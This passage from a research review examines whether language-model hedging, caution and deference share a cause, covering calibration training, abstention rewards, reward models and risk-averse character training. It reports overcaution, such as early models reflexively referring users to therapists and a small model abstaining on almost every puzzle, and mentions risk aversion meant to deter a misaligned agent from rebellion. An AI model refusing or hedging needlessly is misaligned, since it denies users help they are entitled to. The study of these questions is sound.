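Liu and colleagues tested the result on ten question sets, using a faithfulness score they adapted from earlier work. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

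| Average faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-knowledge test | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numerical confidence | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, hedges after rewriting | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 on faithfulness and GPT-5 scored 0.61, both with a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful.

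Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen, which was slightly less faithful after standard reinforcement learning than before it. For Llama, the improvement was 9%. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, RLMF made Llama's reports of its consistency more faithful, but made the consistency itself a worse guide to accuracy. The study compares the consistency of a model's samples with its accuracy using the Brier score, where lower is better. Llama's score was 0.33 before training, 0.20 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.26 after RLMF.

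The hedges in RLMF came from Gemini, much as Pham and Tran's came from a separate network's labels. RLMF therefore shows that a system of two models can produce faithful hedges, but not that the trained model would hedge well in its own prose. Human annotators preferred the rewritten hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness. They did not test whether the hedges made readers check the right sentences, which even a natural hedge can fail to do.

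### A number at the end or a marker during reasoning

A confidence score given after the answer cannot change the reasoning that led to it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state its confidence at the end and another to write a marker whenever it became uncertain while reasoning.

The reward for the final number was the stated confidence $q$ if the answer was right and $-q$ if it was wrong. Like PPO-C's reward and unlike RLCR's, it does not favour honesty. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $(2p-1)q$, so the model does best by stating full confidence whenever $p$ is above one half and zero confidence whenever it is below.

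Training nonetheless worked well, presumably because it stopped far short of that policy. On the main calibration test, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Across five question sets, ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119. Average stated confidence on the main test dropped from 0.87 to 0.40, which alone would have lowered ECE, but the model also became better at recognising its errors. Before training, its confidence was only 0.09 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. After training, the gap was between 0.16 and 0.36, depending on the question set.

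The marker had a different reward: a right answer earned 5 without it and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If $p$ is the chance of being right, writing the marker gives a higher expected reward when $3.5p$ exceeds $5p - 2(1-p)$, which happens when $p$ is below about 57%.

After training, the model used the marker in 69% of its responses, up from 39%. The paper says the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, but its detailed results show that these figures are shares of all answers. The table uses the average accuracy to convert them to shares of wrong answers.

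| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the marker | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers with the marker | 3% | 36% |
| AUROC, using the absence of the marker as confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 |

By this rough calculation, the marker became much more common but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly lowered its threshold for expressing doubt. That can be worthwhile if missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check, but it is not the same as learning which answers are weak. Average accuracy also rose from 18% to 29%, but part of this may come from formatting, because the untrained model ended its response with the required answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained one almost always did.

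Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to look up documents. Using the final number gave 41.6% exact answers with searches on 48% of questions, while using the marker gave 40.9% with searches on 61%. For deciding whether a whole question needs help, the number therefore gave slightly more accurate results with fewer searches.

### What changed inside the model

The two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, but affected the activations differently. Guo and colleagues compared each trained model with the original using centred kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The measure stayed at 1 in every layer at the position of the final confidence number, but fell increasingly in the later layers at the position of the marker.

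The researchers conclude that training the final number mostly changed how the model converted an existing estimate of its uncertainty into digits, while the marker required new internal states. Other results fit this account. Training for the final number changed the model's token predictions mainly at the confidence digit and little in the reasoning, whereas training for the marker also changed predictions for the words around it. When the researchers replaced the activations at the confidence digit, the output barely changed. Replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect, which suggests the model had formed its estimate before it reached the number.

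The claim that the first kind of training left representations "completely unchanged" is too strong. The alignment measure ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, and the weights did change. The researchers' own plots of the final layer also show the activations in a cleaner order from low to high confidence after training, which suggests that the representations changed. All of this evidence comes from one small model and concerns the positions where the model expresses uncertainty, not how it behaves when a user asks for something dangerous.

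The study also provides little evidence about ordinary hedges. The researchers describe using a language model to judge from the reasoning text alone whether a wrong answer sounded confident or doubtful. However, the published shares of confident errors, 92.4% before training and 34.9% after, exactly match the shares of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5, so they seem to reflect the stated numbers and not the wording. In one printed example, the reasoning includes "I'm not sure" and the final confidence is 0.05, but a count of such phrases would be needed to show that training the stated confidence changes the wording.

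### Reinforced Hesitation: when "I don't know" earns more than an error

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. RLVR gives it no reason to do so, because an abstention and a wrong answer both earn 0, while a guess might earn 1. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. Answering has an expected reward of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, so it beats abstaining only if

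$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 10, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 91%.

Telling a model about such penalties does not have the same effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicit penalties of up to 100 and permission to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond better.

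Training worked much better. The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 difficult mathematics problems. The figures for abstention at a penalty of 1 and for right answers at a penalty of 10 are 100% minus the other published shares.

| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

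The abstentions were selective, since a model that declined 34% of problems at random would still have got about 7.5% wrong. But higher penalties made the model give up many more right answers for each wrong one it avoided. With a penalty of 1, it lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. With a penalty of 10, it lost about three right answers for every wrong one. That exchange is reasonable when a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but bad when errors do little harm.

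A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, became cautious about everything before it learned where caution was worthwhile. It trained on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on up to 97% of the easy puzzles early in training. By step 300, this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. Researchers who examined only an early checkpoint, or only the highest penalty, would have concluded that training had taught the model to abstain regardless of difficulty.

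Abstention was also hard to adjust by instruction. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with varying penalties, stating the current penalty in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

When errors carried no penalty, Reinforced Hesitation did as well as an RLCR-style model that abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold. When errors were penalized, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher. But a calibrated confidence score is more flexible, because a user can choose a new threshold without retraining the model.

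### Whether caution changed as well

None of the four studies reports results on refusals of harmful or harmless requests, safety warnings or deference to users in its main experiments. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and response length for RLCR, while Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, faithfulness and the quality of the hedges. Guo and colleagues measured when their models looked things up, which is a careful response to doubt but not a refusal.

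Reinforced Hesitation comes closest to measuring caution, because a model that abstains to avoid a penalty is choosing the safer option. But it trains and tests models only on questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether a model that learned to decline hard mathematics would also become more reluctant to discuss medicines or make a risky investment. These methods show that training can make expressed uncertainty more informative, but leave open whether it can do so without affecting caution elsewhere.

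The models from the Reinforced Hesitation experiments could be used to test the bundle hypothesis directly, since those trained on mathematics differ mainly in the penalty. Researchers could give each model harmless requests that sound dangerous, false claims from a confident user, and choices between a safe payment and a gamble. If refusals, deference and risk aversion all rose with the penalty, learning to abstain would have made the models more cautious in general. If they did not change while abstention rose by 34 points, the hypothesis would lose support, although this training differs from harmlessness training.

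RLCR and the final-number training would need an additional control, because both can lower a model's average confidence while improving how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If such a model also began to refuse more often, either change could be the cause. A third model, trained to state the same low confidence on every answer, would help show which. If it refused just as often, the lower average confidence would be the more likely cause.

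## Whether hedging, caution and deference rise together

The bundle hypothesis requires some way for training about harm to change how a model talks about harmless things. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a clear case in which Anthropic's researchers saw guarded behaviour spread well beyond dangerous requests, although this behaviour was not hedging.

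### What counted as harmless in 2022

In the conversations about harm, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each step, and the conversation continued from it. Training treated the other reply as the better one. The researchers did this to explore how badly the model could behave, but later recommended that others mostly do the reverse, because their data showed the model what to avoid and very little of what to do instead. They thought a model could probably get a very good score with replies such as "I can't answer that". This only requires recognising harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

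Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This is good evidence that caution and one form of deference can spread together, since such replies avoid the user's problem and send the user to an expert. The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the behaviour by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

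However, "you should see a therapist" is a firm recommendation, and the same paper contains a hint that the training discouraged at least one kind of hedge. The researchers tested their reward model on comparisons that they had written themselves. In three cases it was confidently wrong, and in each it preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The reply "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" lost to one claiming that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.)

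Three examples are not much evidence. The reward model had trained only on text written by models, so these replies were unlike its training data. The question was also harmless, and the comparisons about helpfulness probably trained the reward model to give empty answers low scores. Still, the reward model had also trained on comparisons about harm, and these had not led it to give expressions of doubt higher scores in general.

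The two kinds of comparison conflict, and reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model can satisfy both by being guarded only on dangerous prompts, if it can tell them from ordinary ones. Larger reward models did better on both kinds at once. The spread of guardedness may therefore partly reflect a failure to distinguish prompts, and it might shrink as models improve.

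Deference also fits the hypothesis less well than caution does. Comparisons about harm reward a model for referring people to experts, but they also reward it for continuing to refuse a user who presses for something dangerous. The same training could increase deference to experts and reduce deference to users, so tests of the hypothesis should measure the two separately.

The Anthropic team noted that OpenAI had not included harmlessness training in its work on InstructGPT, which supports the earlier conclusion that such training was unlikely to have caused that model's hedging.

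### Separate rules in OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's written guidance treats hedging, caution and deference separately. The 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a separate section for limits on harmful content. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says this section is meant to cover every reason for refusing a request, while other sections cover conversational manner and formatting. The outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the type of rule most easily overridden, and "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule, which ranks one step higher.

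OpenAI evidently did not intend hedging, caution and deference to rise together. A model that followed this version would refuse some requests, disagree with users when they were wrong, and say when it was unsure. But separate rules can still increase these behaviors together if one sentence satisfies several rules. The outline also lists a rule to provide information "without giving regulated advice". When someone asks about a medicine, "this may not apply to you, so ask your doctor" seems to follow that rule and also looks like an expression of uncertainty. If a grader rewards the sentence, the reward does not show which rule earned it.

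### A reward model trained on politeness

A side result in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) shows how a reward model could come to link hedging with politeness. The paper is mainly about whether teaching a reward model to prefer harmful advice in one field makes it prefer harmful advice in others. As a control, Puri and Prakash also trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. They had not matched the answers in each pair for length or hedging.

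| Control pairs | Politer answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 |
| Average number of hedge words | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 41% | 0% |
| Hedge words per 100 tokens | 4.37 | 4.13 |

The politer answers contained 37% more hedge words. Puri and Prakash then tested the reward model on 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice. Within each pair, they compared the difference in reward with the difference in number of hedges. The rank correlation was 0.07 before politeness training and 0.26 after.

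Nothing in this training concerned uncertainty. Both answers in a pair recommended the same action, and neither came with a record of how sure its author was. The reward model only had to learn which features went with the preferred answer, and hedge words were among them. Harmlessness training could work the same way. If the replies that win comparisons about harm also tend to be courteous and full of qualifications, a reward model could learn to score all of these features higher. A language model trained against it would then become more guarded and hedge more, but its hedging would not depend on how likely its answers were to be correct.

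The experiment supports only part of that account. The politer answers had more hedges mainly because they were longer; relative to their length, they had just 6% more hedge words (last row of the table). The reward model already gave higher scores to longer answers before this training, and the published correlations do not control for length, so its apparent preference for hedges may be partly due to length.

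The rise in the correlation also does not mean that each hedge earned more reward. Before training, the differences in reward between harmful and sound answers were very large, with a standard deviation of 13.3. After training it was only 2.3. Multiplying each correlation by the corresponding standard deviation gives a rough estimate of how many points of reward went with a typical difference in hedging:

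$$0.07 \times 13.3 \approx 0.9 \qquad\qquad 0.26 \times 2.3 \approx 0.6$$

By this estimate, hedges added no more points than before. They explained more of the variation in scores because the reward model had become much less sensitive to other things, including whether the advice was harmful. The estimate is crude because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, but it suggests a second way surface features such as hedging could gain influence. Narrow training can make a reward model less sensitive to substance, so that these features explain a larger share of the remaining variation.

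Politeness and hedging evidently need not occur together, even in the data that linked them on average. In the printed example of a control pair, someone asks about headaches at work. The politer answer is warm and fairly direct, while the answer labelled worse contains "might", "in many cases", "generally" and "usually".

The politeness training also did not make the Llama-based reward model safer. The model never preferred the harmful answer beforehand, but did so in 9.5% of pairs afterwards. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may be part of the reason, because the harmful answers in the test contained more of them on average (3.40 against 2.63). If so, training the model to prefer hedged prose also made it slightly more likely to prefer bad advice. The test does not measure caution, since the researchers deliberately made the bad advice too timid in some cases and too bold in others,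 but it shows that a reward model's preference for careful wording can rise while its preference for sound advice falls.

The study is also limited because Puri and Prakash did not train any language model against these reward models. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, a language model's expressed confidence did not change when its reward model penalised hedging, so a reward model's preference does not always affect what the language model writes.

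The result also has to be reconciled with the strong penalty on hedges that Fein and colleagues found in reward models from the same Skywork series. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to one-line answers, whereas Puri and Prakash counted hedge words in paragraphs of advice. A reward model could easily penalize an admission of ignorance and give no weight to "usually" and "may".

### Stable risk attitudes in deployed models

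Hedging, caution and deference can rise together across models only if each is a fairly stable property of a model. Sun, Min and colleagues tested this for caution in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026). They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and dividing money between investments. In each task, the model or person first rated how risky the situation was, then chose one of five actions ranging from cautious to aggressive.

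Asking for both answers separates a model that misjudges danger from one that tolerates it. Suppose two models both rate the risk to a drone at 0.6, and one slows down while the other flies on. Their beliefs are the same, so the difference must lie in their attitude to risk. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve for each model showing the expected action $E(x)$ at every level of perceived risk $x$, and summarised it by the area underneath:

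$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

This area runs from 1 for a model that always picks the most cautious action to 5 for one that always picks the most aggressive. It is unrelated to the AUROC used elsewhere for confidence scores.

Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4, the sixth, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement among the rankings when Grok 4 is left out (Kendall's W = 1.00, p = 0.017). With Grok 4 included, the ranks they describe give a W of 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10 by the same approximation.

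Luck is an unlikely explanation for the agreement among these five models, even though dropping the one model that disagrees is a poor way to test for agreement. If the order of the five were random in each task, the chance of all three orders matching would be 1 in 14,400. Being free to drop any one of the six models raises that chance to no more than about 1 in 2,400. The safest conclusion is that most of these models have a stable attitude to risk and at least one does not.

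The bundle hypothesis requires this kind of stability, but the stability does not favour it over its rivals. Sun and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced the attitudes. They recorded ratings and choices but did not measure hedging. They also found that the models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, which makes it harder to detect whether a second trait varies with them.

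The method would transfer well to hedging. Researchers could fit a similar curve for each model, replacing perceived risk with the model's confidence in an answer, and the action with its chance of hedging. Two equally confident models can hedge at different rates, just as two models that perceive the same risk can act differently. If models that act cautiously at a given level of perceived risk also hedge more at a given level of confidence, differences in knowledge cannot explain the relationship between the two traits.

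### Training risk aversion directly

A correlation among finished models cannot show what would happen if a developer deliberately changed one trait. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues made such a change in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026). They aimed to make AI agents cautious about their own resources, on the theory that a cautious agent with bad goals would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion.

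They wanted a particular degree of caution and defined it with a utility function, which gives the value of gaining $x$ dollars:

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Under this function, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A coin flip for $100 pays $50 on average but is worth only as much as a guaranteed $38, so the agent should prefer a guaranteed $40. It should still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. An agent that refuses every gamble would fail the test, and so would a reckless one.

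Dhoot and colleagues wrote this disposition into 12 versions of a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". For each version, they put the constitution in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which never saw the constitution, to assign its own answers the same probabilities as the first copy would. The training prompts were 960 everyday decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, and did not resemble the numerical gambles in the main test.

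The table shows how training changed four models. The first column gives the share of gambles on which the model made the suitably cautious choice, before training and for the best of the 12 trained versions. The second column shows how often the model's answers matched risk-averse statements, and the third shows how often they favoured a myopic reward, meaning a smaller one that comes sooner. Both compare the original model with the average of the 12 versions, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the myopic-reward score after training on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection.

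| Model | Cautious choices | Risk-averse statements | Myopic reward | Myopic reward, unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 51% → 97% | 25% → 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 51% → 97% | 7% → 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 73% → 64% | 55% → 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 53% → 81% | 33% → 72% | 53% |

In the Gemma models, caution rose a great deal, and a preference for quick rewards came with it, although nobody had trained that preference. The bundle hypothesis requires this kind of spread, though between different traits. Preferring quick rewards is also plausibly part of a cautious character, since a later reward may never arrive.

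In the two Qwen models, training on the mineral keeper, the unrelated character used as a check, produced about half the increase, although its constitution contains nothing about risk or money. Some of the side effect must therefore come from this type of training in general. A study of harmlessness training would need a similar control, because any further training might change how often a model hedges.

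The mineral keeper constitution also raised both Gemma models' agreement with risk-averse statements, from 51% to 65% in the smaller model and 67% in the larger. It describes someone meticulous, honest and welcoming, and a model may infer that such a person is also careful with money. That would fit Anthropic's account of post-training as the selection of a character. Dhoot and colleagues cite the same account to explain why statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") generally worked better than procedures for particular situations. In Qwen3.8-27B, agreement with risk-averse statements averaged 95% after training on the identity versions and 66% after training on the procedural ones.

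The other side effects are harder to interpret. Dhoot and colleagues report only modest or inconsistent changes in power-seeking, the wish to survive and wealth-seeking, but some of these scores may be reversed, so that a high score means less of the trait. In all four models, a control character for whom there is "no such thing as enough" scored lowest for wealth-seeking, and the mineral keeper scored highest. The scores would make more sense if they counted answers that rejected wealth.

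Caution also stayed narrow in some respects. The best Gemma-4-31B version became much more cautious with computing time, making the suitable choice 81% of the time, up from 23%. Its score did not change on gambles with human lives, and it barely changed on gambles with a user's money. The result for money was intended, because under the constitution the model should apply the user's attitude to risk there. When the researchers asked the same version how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble, it always chose too little, typically nothing. The model had learned to apply caution only to certain things, but not how much caution was appropriate.

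Dhoot and colleagues did not measure hedging. Their "Verbal Uncertainty" test replaces the numerical probabilities in the questions with words such as "likely" and checks whether the model still makes the right choice. Hedges in these models' answers would be easy to count, but any decrease could be due to the constitutions, which told the models to write out their calculations and then state the choice "calmly, without anxiety, regret, or drama".

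Qwen3.8-27B's answers matched risk-averse statements 81% of the time on average, yet even its best version made the suitably cautious choice on only 39% of gambles. Qwen3.5-9B moved the other way, becoming slightly more cautious in its choices and less so in its statements. The same training can affect a model's statements and choices differently, so a model that hedges more may not choose more cautiously.

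### Directions for hedging and refusal

Researchers can also look for a common cause inside the model. If one internal feature controlled hedging, refusal and deference, changing it should change all three. Ji and colleagues derived a direction for verbal uncertainty by contrasting questions that a model answered with much expressed doubt and questions it answered with little. Adding this direction made models hedge more and decline to answer more often. Their results are partial evidence for a shared feature.

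The overlap arises partly because the scale used to find the direction gave "I don't know" a high score for verbal uncertainty. The refusals were also admissions of ignorance on trivia questions, which are different from refusals to explain how to build a bomb. The experiment therefore links hedging with abstaining, but it doesn't show whether either is related to caution about harm.

The same technique could address that question. Researchers would obtain a direction for refusal by contrasting requests that a model refuses as dangerous with similar requests it answers. They could then measure the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one for verbal uncertainty. A cosine of 1 would mean the directions are identical, and 0 would mean they are perpendicular, with no shared component.

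A small overlap between the hedging and refusal directions would mean little in practice, even if it were far above chance. In a layer with 4,096 activations, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance. But removing the refusal direction from the hedging direction would still leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2}$, or 98%, of its length, and the remainder might work just as well.

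Steering the model would be more informative than measuring the angle between the refusal and hedging directions. Researchers could add the refusal direction while the model answers harmless questions and count the hedges in the answers it still gives. They could also remove the refusal direction from the hedging direction and check whether steering with the remainder still makes the model sound doubtful. If adding the refusal direction produces more hedges and steering with the remainder no longer works, refusal and hedging share a mechanism. If adding the refusal direction does not change the number of hedges, the two are largely separate inside the model, even if they are correlated across models.

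At least one broad trait appears to have a simple internal form. Puri and Prakash cite earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of narrow harmful data all developed a similar "misalignment direction". Steering along that direction could produce misaligned behaviour, and removing it could suppress that behaviour. A direction for a generally timid character might exist too, but it would support the bundle hypothesis only if it changed refusals, deference and hedging on harmless questions.

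Puri and Prakash's main result shows a risk in comparing directions before and after training. In their Llama reward model, the angle between the activations for sound and harmful advice shrank from about 28° to 4° at the token from which the model computes its score. The drop was nearly the same whether they trained the model to prefer harm or politeness. In Llama language models trained with DPO on the harmful pairs, the angle grew from 19° to more than 50°. Training can evidently move representations closer together or further apart for reasons unrelated to what it teaches. If the directions for hedging and refusal became more similar after harmlessness training, researchers would need to check that training on something unrelated did not have the same effect.

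### Why three correlations cannot test for one cause

Scoring many models on caution, deference and hedging would show whether the three traits correlate. The simplest form of the bundle hypothesis requires positive correlations, but with only three traits, finding them almost never counts as a test of the hypothesis.

In a one-factor model, a single hidden quantity, here a general guardedness, accounts for all the correlations. Each trait has a loading $\lambda$, which is its correlation with the hidden factor. The correlation between any two traits is then the product of their loadings:

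$$r_{CD} = \lambda_C\lambda_D \qquad r_{CH} = \lambda_C\lambda_H \qquad r_{DH} = \lambda_D\lambda_H$$

where $C$, $D$ and $H$ stand for caution, deference and hedging. Suppose, in an invented case, that the correlations are 0.6 between caution and deference, 0.3 between caution and hedging, and 0.4 between deference and hedging. Solving for the first loading gives

$$\lambda_C = \sqrt{\frac{r_{CD}\,r_{CH}}{r_{DH}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.4}} \approx 0.67$$

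and the other two are 0.89 for deference and 0.45 for hedging. Multiplying them in pairs returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 exactly.

This perfect fit is no evidence for a common cause. With three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match, a solution nearly always exists when the correlations are positive. The exceptions occur when a loading would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because each loading is itself a correlation. For example, lowering the correlation between caution and hedging from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the loading for deference to about 1.1.

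Other causes would produce almost the same numbers. For example, deference might separately increase caution and hedging, without any hidden guardedness. The correlation between caution and hedging would then be $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, compared with 0.3 in the invented data. With 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, which is too wide to distinguish the two explanations. Real models are also not independent, because many share a developer, a pretrained version or training data.

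A fourth measure makes the one-factor model testable. Suppose researchers add risk aversion, $R$, measured with gambles like those in Dhoot and colleagues' study. Four traits have six correlations but only four loadings, and one factor now requires that

$$r_{CD}\,r_{HR} = r_{CH}\,r_{DR} = r_{DH}\,r_{CR}$$

If risk aversion has a loading of 0.6, its correlations should be about 0.40 with caution, 0.54 with deference and 0.27 with hedging, and all three products should be about 0.16. If its correlation with hedging were only 0.05, the product that includes that correlation would be 0.03 and a single factor would not fit. Caution, deference and risk aversion would then probably form one group, with hedging only weakly related to them.

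The fourth measure should not closely duplicate any of the other three. Refusals and safety warnings, for instance, would correlate because dangerous requests prompt both, and that extra correlation would break the equality even if a general guardedness existed.

### Length, topic and an intervention

Even a good fit could come from the length of the answers. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, a 5-sentence answer has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance. Longer answers also have more room for warnings and for advice to see a professional. A model that writes long answers could therefore score high on all three traits without being timid. If length correlated at 0.5 with caution and 0.6 with hedging, it could by itself produce the whole correlation of 0.3 in the invented example.

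Counting hedges per sentence would help correct for answer length. Subtracting the effect of total length would be less reliable because hedges themselves make answers longer, so the subtraction would also remove some of the hedging being measured.

Topic can also confound the results. Medical questions call for warnings, referrals and hedges, while geography questions do not, so correlating the three traits across questions might show only that some subjects are sensitive. Researchers should therefore give every model the same questions and correlate the traits across models within each topic.

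An experiment would be better evidence than correlations. Researchers could take one checkpoint that had been through supervised fine-tuning and train one copy on comparisons about harm and another on the same number of comparisons about helpfulness. This is practical because Anthropic collected the two kinds separately in 2022, with 42,000 comparisons about harm and 44,000 about helpfulness in its first set. Researchers could then ask both copies harmless questions and count how often each refuses, refers the user to an expert, gives in to a mistaken user, or hedges.

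Researchers could learn more by repeating the experiment with equal hedging in the preferred and rejected replies. Puri and Prakash balanced their harmful medical pairs this way, with the two answers averaging 5.76 and 5.85 hedge words. If comparisons about harm increased hedging only when the preferred replies hedged more, the model would have copied the style of those replies, and a developer could prevent the increase by editing the data. If hedging rose even with balanced replies, learning to avoid harm would have changed the model's manner more generally, as we would expect if preference tuning selects a character.

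If hedging rose equally after tuning on helpfulness comparisons, the cause would be preference tuning in general, not the harmlessness part of it. If hedging rose in none of the copies, the bundle hypothesis would fail for that model, no matter how well its three traits correlated with those of other models.

Researchers should also measure the models' confidence in their answers and compare how often each copy hedges at the same level of confidence. Harmlessness training might make a model less accurate, or less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, and extra hedges could then accurately reflect that change. Researchers could run the reverse test on the models trained to abstain, described earlier.

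### What uninformative hedges would imply

Evidence that a model's hedges don't follow its uncertainty would counter the objection that uncertainty already explains the hedges, leaving less need for the bundle hypothesis to explain them by guardedness. It would not show that hedging, caution and deference share a cause, because hedging can also be a separate habit of speech.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a probability of one third to each of three sources of a model's hedges: its uncertainty, a general guardedness (the bundle hypothesis), and a separate habit of speech. If a test rules out uncertainty without favouring either of the others, the probability of each rises to one half. The bundle hypothesis has become more probable, but it is still only as likely as a separate habit of speech.

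Uncertainty remains a partial explanation for models' hedging, because the hedges examined earlier carried some information about it, though usually not much. The rest of the hedging could come from guardedness, habit or both.

These two sources should produce unnecessary hedges in different places. If the hedges come from a habit learned from particular examples, they should be most common in the subjects and phrasings of those examples, and they should not change when a developer adjusts how readily the model refuses. If they come from general guardedness, they should appear even in answers to questions like the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, where nobody had a safety reason to reward them, and they should become rarer when the developer trains the model to refuse fewer harmless requests.
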